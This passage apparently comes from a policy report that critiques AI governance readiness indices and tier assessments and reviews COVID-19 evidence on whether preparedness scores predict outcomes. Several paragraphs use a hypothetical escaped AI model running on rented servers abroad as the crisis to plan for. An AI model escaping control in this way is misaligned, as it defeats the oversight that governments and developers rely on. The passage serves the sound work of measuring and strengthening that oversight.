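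Levy Yeyati related the scores to income per person, adjusting separately for Latin America and the Caribbean. A doubling of income was associated with about 4.9 more points on the Oxford index, 4.7 on the IMF index and 2.2 on the AGILE Index. Income and region together accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in Oxford scores, 43 per cent for the IMF and 33 per cent for AGILE. Latin American countries scored 9 points lower on the Oxford index and 10 points lower on AGILE than their incomes would predict. This gap may reflect a real weakness, or the indices may miss policies published in Spanish and Portuguese.

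Levy Yeyati's comparison of Latin America with the rest of the world seems to count most countries twice. It lists 364 observations for the Oxford index, which the study says covers 183 countries. If the regressions have the same fault, the estimated effects of income would be about right but would look more certain than they are. The study also describes the link between income and most indices as "mostly rather weak" in one place and as strong in another. The figures suggest a moderate link.

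Mandon's solution is to compare each country's IMF score with what one would expect from its economy. An "overperformer" scores above both the average for its income group and the level implied by its economic complexity. Singapore, Denmark and South Korea qualify, but the United States and Switzerland do not, because their high scores are about what one would expect. Kazakhstan also qualifies. Its exports are mostly oil, gas and minerals, and it ranked 121st out of 130 countries on research complexity, but its IMF score was high for an upper-middle-income country.

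Comparing countries' actual scores with their predicted scores is a good way to find countries whose policies are worth studying, but a poor way to rate readiness. A high score for its income does not help a poor country handle an escaped model. The gap between the two scores also includes the errors in both measures. Kazakhstan's result may reflect good policy, or an export-based measure that undervalues an oil economy.

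The designer of a readiness index should publish the scores together with their correlation with income per person. If income predicted the ranking almost perfectly, a finance ministry would learn little from the index.

### Indices made from other indices

Index makers often use other indices as ingredients. Schwab and colleagues did so in the composite score of their jurisdictions. One of its six equal groups, on democracy and AI governance infrastructure, is the average of up to seven ratings:

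- the status of the country's AI regulator
- its AI legislation
- its IMF AI Preparedness score
- its Oxford Insights rank
- its score on an index of AI and democratic values
- its score on Transparency International's corruption index
- its score on an index of democratic AI readiness.

The group on resources and compute includes Stanford's Vibrancy Tool, and the group on economic weight includes Stanford data on AI investment and use.

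When all seven ratings are available, the IMF and Oxford ratings each have a weight of a seventh of a sixth, or 2.4 per cent, so an error in one of them has little effect on the total. If Oxford Insights moved a country five places, as it did with Türkiye, the country's total would change by less than 0.01 on a scale of 10. This is adequate for a score meant only to show a range, but a readiness index built in the same way would have more serious problems.

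One problem is that some factors are counted more than once. A new AI law raises the legislation rating, and may also raise the Oxford rank and the rating for democratic values. Income per person enters the economic group directly, and again through every index that tends to rise with wealth. Schwab and colleagues prevented one obvious case by using the higher of a country's own legislation rating and its EU legislation rating, so that EU members did not get credit twice. Removing overlaps inside the published indices would have required separating those indices into their components.

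The Oxford index itself draws on other indices. According to *Data Critique*, a student project at the University of California, Los Angeles, the sources of the 2024 edition include the Economist Intelligence Unit's Inclusive Internet Index and a mobile connectivity index from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association. Each was used in two parts of the same pillar. A figure on mobile networks might therefore pass through the GSMA index and the Oxford index before reaching a third score, where few readers could trace it to its source.

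Agreement between indices is also less convincing when they share data. Suppose two indices each average two equally variable measurements, one of which they share, and all three measurements are unrelated. The indices would still have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation of 0.93 between the IMF and Oxford indices is too high to come from a few common sources alone, but it is weaker confirmation than the same correlation between two separate studies would be.

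Averaging similar indices can also obscure the information that matters most. A readiness score might combine the IMF index, the Oxford index and a new measure of a government's powers to inspect AI developers, with equal weights and equal spread. If the first two have a correlation of 0.93 and the inspection measure is unrelated to both, holding either of the first two constant would remove 77 per cent of the variance in the total. Holding the inspection measure constant would remove only 21 per cent, despite its weight of a third. The score would therefore mostly measure development, although its equal weights would make it look balanced.

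The data in an index also go out of date at different rates. The snapshot by Schwab and colleagues dates from July 2026, but its IMF scores use data from 2023. That lag matters little for school systems or broadband, which change slowly, but it would matter a great deal for the number of people a government employs to test models.

Levy Yeyati proposes a composite that avoids some of these faults. Its designer would break the existing indices into their smallest parts and sort these into six pillars, such as governance, skills and infrastructure. Where two parts measure nearly the same thing, the designer would keep one and use the other as a check. Anyone could then see what each pillar contained and change the weights. But the parts would still come from the IMF, Oxford Insights, Stanford and similar publishers, so the composite would leave out anything they don't collect, such as whether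 a government agency may inspect a model before its release.

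## Tiers and country profiles without a total score

The two indices that Yi Zeng's team in Beijing published in 2025 gave every country a total score, but they ranked different countries first. An assessment that Zeng co-led in 2026 has no total. It rates how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI on 22 separate indicators, giving each country a tier of S (the highest), A, B, C or D on each one. Because it has no weights or ranking, it avoids deciding how much testing skill makes up for a missing law. But the rules for assigning tiers involve similar judgements, which readers are less likely to notice.

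### Who made the assessment

The assessment is a chapter of a report for the World Internet Conference. Zeng, of Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The eleven members of the writing group were all from those two Beijing institutions, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences or the conference. Many others contributed material or comments, including staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, the British Standards Institution and Sri Lanka's computer emergency response team.

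The publisher has close links to the Chinese state and industry. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), its founders include China's national computer emergency response team, the China Internet Network Information Center, Alibaba and Tencent. China's premier, Li Qiang, gave the keynote speech at the opening of its November summit in Wuzhen (The Standard, *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs*, 2026).

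A total score that put China near the top would have been hard to trust from this source, and it would have become the headline. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) is a typical headline of this kind, about a July index that ranked China second. Leaving out the total avoids this problem, but the choice of facts can still favour one country's approach. For example, the top tier for laws requires legal provisions on AI-generated content, which China has. This requirement is reasonable, but outsiders should examine such requirements as carefully as they would weights.

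### 130 yes-or-no facts

The sample consists of 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries including China and Brazil, and a combined group of Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Unlike the survey by Schwab and colleagues, it includes both the United States and China. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh chose countries partly for how much public information was available, and they do not extend their findings to other countries.

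The 22 indicators belong to six dimensions, such as institutions or technical safety. Each indicator consists of four to ten facts, 130 in total. For every country, the researchers used public documents, mainly laws, government announcements and membership lists, to mark each fact yes or no. They turned the resulting 3,120 answers into 528 tiers.

Some facts are about arrangements, such as whether a law requires developers to report incidents. Others are about actions, such as whether an authority has investigated an AI product. Arrangements are recorded as they stood on 31 August 2026, and actions must date from January 2024 or later. Separating the two addresses a weakness of the document counts discussed earlier, which don't show whether a government has applied its rules.

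Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also set rules for counting laws made above and below the national level, which cause trouble in other indices. They count EU regulations that apply directly in member states for France, Germany and Italy, so these countries get credit for the AI Act. They also count state and provincial laws and note where they apply, which matters most for the United States.

Two exclusions could instead make a government look less prepared than it is. The assessment counts only rules that mention AI, so it gives no credit for general cybersecurity and data protection law or for strong general emergency powers. It also leaves out frontier AI in military settings.

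### The rule for incident reporting

Every indicator has its own rule. The researchers start with the conditions for S and work down until they reach a tier whose conditions the country meets. The rule for incident reporting, indicator 3.2, uses six facts:

- an official channel for reporting AI incidents (3.2.1)
- a legal duty to report them (3.2.2)
- coverage of near misses, meaning events that almost caused harm (3.2.3)
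- formal arrangements for sharing reports between institutions or with the public (3.2.4)
- a published record that officials have received or handled a specific incident (3.2.5)
- an official response to an incident listed in a public database (3.2.6).

| Tier | Conditions for incident reporting |
|---|---|
| S | Channel, duty, sharing and handling record, plus either near-miss coverage or an official response |
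| A | Channel, duty and handling record |
| B | Any one of channel, duty and sharing; or both handling record and official response |
| C | Either a handling record or an official response |
| D | None of the above |

A country that meets every condition except the handling record has five of the six facts but gets B, because both S and A require that record. A second country that has only a channel, a duty and a handling record gets A. An index that weighted the facts equally would score the first country 83 and the second 50.

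The rule is defensible because a reporting system that has never processed a report may not work, while the second country has shown that its system does something. Unlike a weighted sum, the rule does not let near-miss coverage and sharing arrangements make up for the lack of any practice.

But a country that imports its AI and uses little of it in hospitals and banks may have had no incidents to record since 2024, however good its reporting system is. The emergency response indicator has a better rule, since it accepts an exercise with an AI scenario in place of a real incident. Accepting exercises would improve the incident reporting rule too.

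Tier B is also wide. Six yes-or-no facts can combine in 64 ways, and 50 of those combinations give B. A country whose only arrangement is an online form for reporting AI incidents gets B, as does the country with five facts. A single fact can also move a country two tiers. A country with all six facts gets S, but drops to B if the researchers fail to find its handling record.

A weighted score could separate A from B in exactly the same way, by giving the channel, the duty and the handling record a third of the weight each, giving the other three facts none, and setting the pass mark at 100 per cent. The zero weight for near-miss coverage would then be obvious, and critics would probably question it. The same omission is easy to overlook in the tier rule. A country can even reach S without covering near misses, although the indicator's full name is "Risk incident reporting and near-miss sharing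 mechanisms".

### What the 24 countries have in place

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat a rating of S or A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows how many ratings in each dimension reached those two tiers.

| Dimension | Ratings at S or A | Strongest indicator (countries at S or A) | Weakest indicator (countries at S or A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16) | Resources and oversight within government (7) |
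| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Continuous risk monitoring (16) | Registers and audits of AI systems (6) |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% | Participation in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Deployment controls (5) |
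| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about 8) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

About 39 per cent of the 528 ratings are S or A. Countries do best at writing standards, watching for risks and joining international bodies. They do worst at controlling what companies deploy, and at governing training data, supply chains and open models. Only six countries reached A on incident reporting, and the other 18 lacked a reporting channel, a duty to report or any published record of their use.

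The gap between monitoring and response is especially relevant to the escaped-model scenario. Sixteen countries have stable arrangements for spotting risks, but around 40 per cent have stable arrangements for emergency coordination and recovery, and fewer than 30 per cent for cross-border warnings and exercises. A government could notice a model running on rented servers abroad and still have no practised way of warning the country that hosts them.

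High-income countries are clearly ahead, particularly in legal rules, safety research, evaluation and compliance. Upper-middle-income countries have made progress on institutions and monitoring but are weaker on accountability and coordination. As a group, Egypt, Ethiopia and India are at about the same overall level as the upper-middle-income countries but have larger gaps in technical safety and accountability.

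That last comparison rests on very little evidence. One country accounts for a third of the group's ratings, and India has far more AI expertise than Ethiopia. The high-income average also includes three EU members that share one AI Act, so they are not three independent examples of rich countries with good rules.

To compare income groups, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh count how many of each group's ratings fall into each tier across all the indicators in a dimension. This weights every indicator equally and gives each group something close to a total score, although individual countries don't get one.

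### How missing evidence becomes a low tier

If the researchers found no evidence of an arrangement, they recorded "No". Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that the arrangement may still exist, since governments differ in how much they publish and how easily outsiders can reach their websites. It would have been useful here to separate absences confirmed by a completed search from everything else, as Schwab and colleagues did.

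The tier rules make the problem worse because the higher tiers usually require several facts at once. For example, two countries might both have the channel, the duty and the handling record needed for an A on incident reporting. Researchers have a 95 per cent chance of finding each piece of evidence in the open country and a 75 per cent chance in the more secretive one. If the misses are independent, the open country gets at least an A 86 per cent of the time and the secretive one 42 per cent.

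Averaging the three facts would give expected scores of 95 and 75, a much smaller gap. In practice the misses probably occur together, for example when one inaccessible website holds all three documents, which would shrink the difference between the methods. Either way, some of the gap between rich and poor countries may come from differences in publishing.

The evidence is also difficult for outsiders to review because the appendix gives the rule for every indicator and the type of source for every fact, but not each country's 130 answers. A government that disagrees with its B cannot tell from the appendix which "No" caused it. Outsiders also cannot do the equivalent of a sensitivity analysis by recomputing the tiers under slightly different rules.

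### An A is easier to get on some indicators

The 51 per cent for institutions and the 27 per cent for accountability depend both on what governments have done and on how demanding each rule is, so they are not positions on one scale.

| Indicator | A country can get A with |
|---|---|
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | A bill before parliament and an investigation of one AI product |
| Setting and updating standards | An adopted international standard, a seat on the international AI standards committee and a public standardisation plan |
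| Boundaries of responsibility | Legal duties for at least four of five roles, such as developer, deployer and end user, and enforcement or formal guidance under those duties |
| Capacity building | Domestic training, support for other countries, published guidance and public tools |

The rule for laws is lenient. To earn an A, a country needs an investigation, which can come from a privacy or competition authority, and any one of six kinds of AI rule, including legislation that the government has only submitted to parliament. A country could therefore earn an A because lawmakers are discussing a bill and a data protection office is investigating a chatbot, neither of which would help with a dangerous model. An A for boundaries of responsibility requires binding duties covering most of the AI supply chain, and an authority that has enforced them or at least issued formal guidance on them.

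If the designers had required binding duties for an A on laws, the share for institutions would probably be lower and the gap between the dimensions smaller. Converting indicators to a common scale is therefore as much of a problem here as in a weighted index, except that it happens in the grading rules.

Some facts also count toward more than one indicator. Membership of the international committee on AI standards is a condition for an A on standards and for an A on international participation. These are two of the three indicators on which countries do best. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh allow this, but they do not count a fact twice within one indicator.

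### Company evidence in a country's tier

The assessment covers the actions of businesses and research institutions as well as governments, which has a large effect on indicator 2.3 (red teaming, system-level evaluation and safety auditing). There are two ways to get an A.

A country earns an A if its domestic institutions have published both red-team results for specific models and evaluation results for whole systems or agents. The researchers accept companies' own system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, as evidence of red teaming. A frontier developer that publishes detailed reports can therefore earn its country an A even if the government has no testers, no testing law and no right to see the models. A country can also earn an A if it has arrangements for safety assessment before release, official guidance on methods and published system-level evaluations.

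A country that has official guidance and a law on pre-release assessment, but whose laboratories have published nothing, gets B. Its government has done everything a state can do by legislation and guidance, yet the country is rated below one that hosts a company that publishes but whose government has done nothing.

The problem is again usable capacity. The published results are useful to everyone, including the government, but the company decides what to test and what to leave out. METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report that the unpublished part can change a reader's view of how well the company's monitoring works. The top tier, S, requires pre-release arrangements, so it is better evidence of the state's capacity than A. But the main results combine S and A, and the combined figure of just under 40 per cent of countries doesn't separate public capacity from private capacity.

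A simple fix would be to give this indicator two tiers, one for what public bodies can do and one for what companies publish. An importer with a good testing institute would then rate well on the first, while a host country with weak regulators would rate well only on the second.

The rule for indicator 2.4, on deployment controls, is much stricter about the state. An A requires that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024 and that standing arrangements exist for doing so. The US order of June 2026, after which Anthropic shut down two of its models, would probably meet the first requirement. But it was most likely issued under a general export control law, which would not count as an arrangement for AI. The US could therefore fall short of an A despite having made the most dramatic intervention so far. That would be fair if the purpose is to reward repeatable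 procedures.

None of the 130 facts measures size, and none covers compute. The researchers ask whether a national AI safety institute or an equivalent body exists, so an institute with a hundred technical staff and an office with two both earn a "Yes". The yes-or-no format makes the evidence easy to check, but it leaves out the quantities that determine whether a government could staff a response for a week.

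Tiers still have one advantage over min-max scaling, because a country's tier depends only on its own facts and can't fall when another country improves. The disadvantage is that the requirements stay fixed while AI changes. Published red-team results do not have to be recent, so a country could keep its rating with tests of models that nobody uses any more. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh plan an annual series and will have to raise the requirements from time to time, which will make ratings from before and after each change not comparable.

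### Capacity assessed one risk at a time

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework of Gandhi and colleagues is organized by risk, unlike the World Internet Conference assessment, which is organized by type of governance. The prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks that advanced AI might make easier. For each risk, an assessor fills in the three groups described earlier: vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity.

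The indicators differ a good deal between the two risks. For cyberattacks, coping capacity includes how quickly organisations install security patches, and adaptive capacity includes the supply of future specialists. For chemical and biological attacks, coping capacity includes stockpiles of medicines and training for first responders, and adaptive capacity includes screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Some vulnerability indicators, such as income per person, state capacity and peace, apply to both risks.

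Gandhi and colleagues also discuss transformative capacity, meaning changes that permanently alter a system. They considered treating it separately but placed it under adaptive capacity for now. Their examples include AI tools that find and repair software flaws across government, so AI can appear in the framework as a defence as well as a threat.

They do not object to totals on principle and mention aggregate scores and labels such as "high readiness" as possible outputs. They left these outputs out of the first trial, which was meant to find out whether the data existed.

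### The trial on Australia

The team chose Australia because its members knew the country's AI policy and expected good public data. Australia is also a typical importer of AI. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the American security firm CrowdStrike disrupted banks, airlines, police and telecommunications there and caused losses of more than a billion Australian dollars. Questions about AI laws would not have revealed this exposure to failures in foreign software.

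The table gives a selection of what they found.

| | Chemical and biological attacks | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6; infant deaths of 3.2 per 1,000 births, against 4.0 | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees hit by attacks, against an OECD average of 19.5%; 97.1% internet penetration |
| Coping capacity | Second in the world for disease surveillance and reporting; two of six Queensland hospitals surveyed had run relevant training in the past year | A national response centre that works around the clock; 1.8 million developers on GitHub, 19th in the world |
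| Adaptive capacity | No duty to screen synthetic DNA before sale | 70% of businesses report preventive measures; 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024 |

Sources give very different impressions of the same capacity. The Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' preparedness for epidemics, ranks Australia's healthcare system fifth, yet Australia has little more than half the OECD average number of hospital beds. The International Telecommunication Union puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15 per cent of government bodies followed the government's own security requirements. The top tier probably reflects laws, strategies and institutions, whereas the 15 per cent figure reflects what agencies had done. An assessor who used only the international ranking would have missed the most useful finding in the trial.

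A comparison with other countries can mislead even when it is accurate. Australia ranked second in the world on safeguards for research that could be misused, which suggests excellence, but it scored 50 per cent, so half of the work may remain.

Because the trial had no baseline, Gandhi and colleagues could not judge whether Australia was ready. They could still say where it might improve, in medical stockpiles and supply chains, screening and training for chemical and biological threats, security practice across government, and the cyber workforce. These recommendations are sensible, but a reader could have drawn most of them from the separate sources.

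Some of the evidence is thin. The hospital training figure comes from six hospitals in one state, and the results table's B− for the national response plan apparently comes from the language model Claude, which compared the plan with a NATO standard. Fully assessing 24 countries this way would take a great deal of local research, and the results would not be comparable unless every team used the same sources.

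The tier rules of Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh state explicitly what the best arrangements look like, but the facts they use are mostly about whether something exists. The Australian trial had no such account, and although its data include outcomes such as the share of agencies that meet a standard, they don't specify what share would be enough. A combined version might require, for example, that 80 per cent of government bodies meet the security rules before a country gets an A on cyber defence. Its designers would have to justify that threshold, and there is little evidence on how much protection any given level of compliance provides against attacks by AI.

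### Using the framework to decide on releases

Gandhi and colleagues hope that developers will use such profiles before releasing a model. If a country has low resilience to cyberattacks, a developer might set its model to refuse more requests there. If resilience is high, a model with some ability to attack networks might be a lower priority.

The argument works better for biological attacks, where local hospitals and stockpiles limit the damage, than for cyberattacks. Someone in a well-defended country can use a model to attack a badly defended one, so a developer that relaxed its safeguards where resilience is high would expose other countries, even if the users' own country remained protected. For cyber risk, the developer would need the profile of the victim's country, and it usually can't know who the victim will be.

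The framework also describes a country at one moment, although developers and governments keep changing the conditions. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends it to AI agents and companies, adds measures of what a firm contributes to a society's capacities over time, and applies the new version in an illustrative case study. If this version develops well, assessors could put company contributions in a separate profile, so that the red-teaming tier no longer mixes public and private evidence.

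### The price of having no total

A profile rarely shows which of two countries is better prepared overall. One country is clearly ahead only if it is at least as good on every indicator. If the 22 indicators were unrelated and countries never tied, that would happen in about one pair in two million, or one in 32 with only six indicators. Real indicators tend to rise together and ties are common, so clear cases occur more often, mostly between a rich country with an active AI policy and a poor one without. For countries of similar standing, profiles will nearly always be mixed.

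Leaving out the total score is a loss for some users. An aid agency with money to help five governments has to rank the candidates. A parliament that wants to know whether the country has improved since last year gets a list in which, say, three tiers have risen and two have fallen. For a minister deciding what to fix, however, the list is better than a total.

Readers can also compute a total themselves if the publisher leaves it out. A journalist could give four points for an S, three for an A, and so on down to zero for a D. A country with an A on all 22 indicators would then beat a country with an S on eleven and a C on eleven by 66 points to 55. If an S were worth ten points, an A five and a C one, the second country would win by 121 to 110. The publisher can't control which point values the journalist picks, and the journalist may not realise that they can change which country comes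 out ahead. A publisher that expects readers to add up the grades could print a few defensible totals and show how much they differ.

For many decisions, a few indicators chosen for the purpose would be enough. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh match their indicators to types of risk. For catastrophic risks, including loss of control, they name five: safety research, red teaming, deployment controls, independent verification, and cross-border warnings and exercises. A user who believes that a country needs all five can look for countries with at least an A on each. Only five of the 24 countries score that high on deployment controls, so at most five could pass. Averaging the five tiers could make several more look ready, because strong safety research could offset weak deployment controls.

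## Whether readiness scores predict performance in a crisis

Weighted totals and tiers are of little use if countries that rate well handle emergencies no better than countries that rate badly. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts the outcome it is meant to reflect. The basic test compares countries' scores from before an event with how they then fared. A stricter test checks whether the scores predict this better than a simpler measure, such as income per person.

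Nobody has tested whether scores on a frontier AI index predict how countries perform in a crisis. The closest case is COVID-19, which began to spread within months of the publication of a detailed index of countries' epidemic preparedness.

### Why frontier AI has no direct test yet

No country has yet been through a frontier AI emergency, and even a few cases would be weak evidence, because small groups of countries often produce high correlations between scores and performance by chance. With five countries, a correlation usually has to exceed about 0.88 to count as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in 20. With the 24 countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed, the threshold is about 0.40.

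A single cause may also harm many countries at once. If a fault in one widely used model disrupted banks in 40 countries on the same morning and the developer repaired it that evening, all 40 would recover together, whether they scored 20 or 80. A researcher would have 40 rows of data but close to one observation. The shutdown of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 was similar, since customers everywhere lost access after one government's order to one company.

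Better-prepared countries also notice and report more incidents. If two countries each have 100 AI incidents, and one records 60 while the other records 5, the country with the better reporting system appears to have 12 times as many. All of these problems except the small number of countries also affected the COVID-19 studies to some degree, and differences in reporting affected them badly.

### The 2019 Global Health Security Index

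The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and NTI's main conclusion was that no country was prepared for epidemics (*Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics*, 2019). Gandhi and colleagues later used the index in their trial on Australia.

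CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* describes how the index's team used public sources to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. The answers went into 34 indicators in six categories: prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the risk environment, which covers political and social conditions that make an outbreak more dangerous. The United States came first with 83.5, followed by the United Kingdom with 77.9 and the Netherlands, Australia and Canada with about 75 each. The team labelled every country that scored at least 66.7 "most prepared".

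GHS Index's *United States* profile gives the country 100 for emergency planning and 0 for exercising its plans. Both indicators belong to the rapid response category, whose score of 79.7 is the plain average of its seven indicators. Full marks for exercises would have raised the category score to 94, but the national total by only about two and a half points, assuming equal weights for the six categories, an assumption that nearly reproduces the published total.

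### The early tests

*The Global Health Security Index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) examined how quickly countries detected their first Covid-19 case and how many people died. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries outside China had reported a case. The expected number of infected travellers from China accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in how soon they reported it, and the Global Health Security Index added almost no explanatory power. The 63 per cent figure excludes Nepal, an outlier, and falls to 33 per cent when Nepal is included.

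Countries with higher scores on the index tended to have more deaths per million (a correlation of 0.31). Once Haider and colleagues allowed for other factors, the index no longer significantly predicted deaths. The share of people aged 65 and over did, with each extra percentage point associated with a death rate about 10 per cent higher. The World Health Organization's preparedness reviews, the Joint External Evaluations, predicted deaths no better. Their scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the index, so close agreement between two measures of preparedness does not show that either predicts deaths.

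Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, found a starker result among 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They ranked the countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries as of 15 May 2020 and averaged the four ranks. The rank correlation with the index was −0.41, so countries with better index ranks tended to perform worse. New Zealand came first, although it was 35th in the world on the index. The United States came 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th and the Netherlands last. Australia and South Korea, fourth and ninth on the index, were exceptions and finished near the top.

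The performance measure was itself a composite with equal weights, and one component, the recovery rate, was unreliable. New Zealand's rate was 124 per cent, which is impossible, and Norway's was 0.39 per cent, probably because the data included few of its recoveries. Without that component, Norway would rise from 26th to joint 12th, but the United States, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands would still fill the bottom five places.

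Both studies used data from the first half of 2020, when the virus had hit some well-connected rich countries hard but had not yet spread widely elsewhere. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom for longer. The correlation between index scores and deaths per head was 0.52 early on, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to have fewer deaths per head. The scores did not change during this time, so the index's apparent validity depended on the period studied.

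### The *Lancet* study and trust

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) studied 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021 in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet*. They looked separately at infections per person and at the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who died. A country could be good at stopping the virus from spreading but not at keeping patients alive, or the reverse.

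The researchers first adjusted both outcomes for factors that governments could not quickly change. These included income, population density, altitude and the seasonal risk of pneumonia for infections, and age, body weight and air pollution for the fatality ratio. Age alone accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in the fatality ratio. They then tested 28 other factors one at a time against the adjusted figures, using a strict significance threshold to limit false positives from so many tests.

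Infections and fatality had no meaningful association with the index, any of its six categories, the Joint External Evaluations or measures of health care capacity. Bollyky and colleagues concluded that a high ranking was neither necessary nor sufficient for success, and named Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic as low scorers that had kept both infections and fatality low.

Trust predicted infections better than readiness scores did. Trust in other people accounted for 16.5 per cent of the variation in infections and trust in government for 7.4 per cent. If trust really caused the difference, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in people would have cut infections worldwide by about 40 per cent, and doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by about 13 per cent. Neither kind of trust was associated with the fatality ratio, which makes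 sense if trust mainly affects whether people keep their distance and accept vaccines.

The study compares countries, so it cannot show that trust reduced infections. Low trust also went with inequality and corruption, either of which might be the real cause. The surveys did not cover every country, and the background factors left about 61 per cent of the variation in infections unexplained. Trust is still the factor that the index's makers most plausibly undervalued.

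### Adjusting for age and missing deaths

Reported deaths are a poor basis for comparing a country that tests widely with one that hardly tests. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated that high-income countries recorded about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent. At those rates, 1,000 deaths in each would appear in official figures as about 750 and 90. After allowing for income, countries with index scores 10 per cent higher recorded a 10.6 per cent higher share of their deaths.

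A year earlier, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, had used excess deaths to avoid this problem. Excess deaths are the deaths from all causes beyond what a country would normally expect. The team also adjusted for age with a ratio,

*C* = *D* / Σ *u*ᵢ*p*ᵢ,

where *D* is the country's excess deaths, *u*ᵢ is the American COVID-19 death rate in age group *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the number of people of that age in the country. The bottom of the fraction is the number who would have died at American rates.

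Suppose two countries each had 2,000 excess deaths per million. At American rates, the older country would have had 4,000 and the younger 1,000, so their ratios of actual to expected deaths are 0.5 and 2. The younger country did four times as badly for its age.

Adjusting for age reversed the correlation between the index and excess deaths across 183 countries, from 0.11 to −0.39. After adjusting for income as well, each extra five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. Age matters this much because the sample includes both very young and very old populations. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that adjusting for age barely changed the ranking of a selected group of countries with detailed death records.

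The parts of the index least related to epidemics had most of the predictive power. The risk environment had a correlation of −0.59 with the ratio, while detection had −0.25. A single indicator of government effectiveness reached −0.60, much stronger than the correlation for the whole index. Exercising response plans had only −0.12, which could easily be due to chance. Few countries had done any exercises, so the indicator varied little and its weak correlation doesn't prove that exercises are useless. It is still a reason not to assume that a sensible indicator must predict something.

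The result also depends on the source of the death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues used those from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link disappeared. The estimates differ most for countries that score below 40 on the index, where the institute's are generally two to three times the World Health Organization's. Most of these countries lack reliable death records, so all three groups relied on statistical models.

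This weakens the finding a good deal. If a modeller estimates a poor country's deaths partly from its wealth or health services, and an index scores the country low for similar reasons, the two will agree even if no deaths were counted. Ledesma and colleagues argue that the other two sets of estimates rely too heavily on reported deaths. They may well be right, but nobody can check without better records. Three of the eight authors also worked for NTI, which co-produced the index.

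One way around the problem is to study only countries with reliable death counts. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does this for 59 countries with complete monthly figures. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality. When the paper separates advanced from emerging economies, the association weakens, and in most years it is not statistically significant in either group.

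Advanced economies averaged 58 on the index and emerging ones 47, so the scores mostly separated the richer group from the poorer one. The sample was small and leaned towards richer countries, and it might have missed a weak correlation within each group. But comparing countries within a group is the fairest test for a designer who wants to know whether an index can tell one rich country from another. Among the 57 high-income countries in the 2023 study, the United States, which topped the index, had only the 41st lowest ratio of excess deaths.

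### The outcome changes the answer

*The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies and grouped their results by what each study measured. One study of deaths found opposite results at different times, so it counts twice in the row for deaths.

| Outcome | Studies | No clear link | Higher scores, higher figure | Higher scores, lower figure |
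|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases and testing | 13 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Speed of transmission | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Deaths among known cases | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Deaths in the population | 12 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Recovery and vaccination | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 40 results, 11 went the way the reviewers expected, 12 went the opposite way and 17 showed no clear link. The index appears to predict transmission best and deaths worst. The totals don't settle whether the index predicts performance, because they give a crude count from April 2020 the same weight as a careful estimate from 2023. With results this mixed, a critic or a defender of the index could easily find a published result to cite.

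Some outcomes are also ambiguous. A high number of confirmed cases may mean that the virus was out of control or that testing was working well. *Global ecological analysis of COVID-19 mortality* found that deaths rose with both the index score and the number of doctors per person. Both associations probably arise because countries with higher scores and more doctors tend to have older, richer populations and better records.

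### The reply from the index's makers

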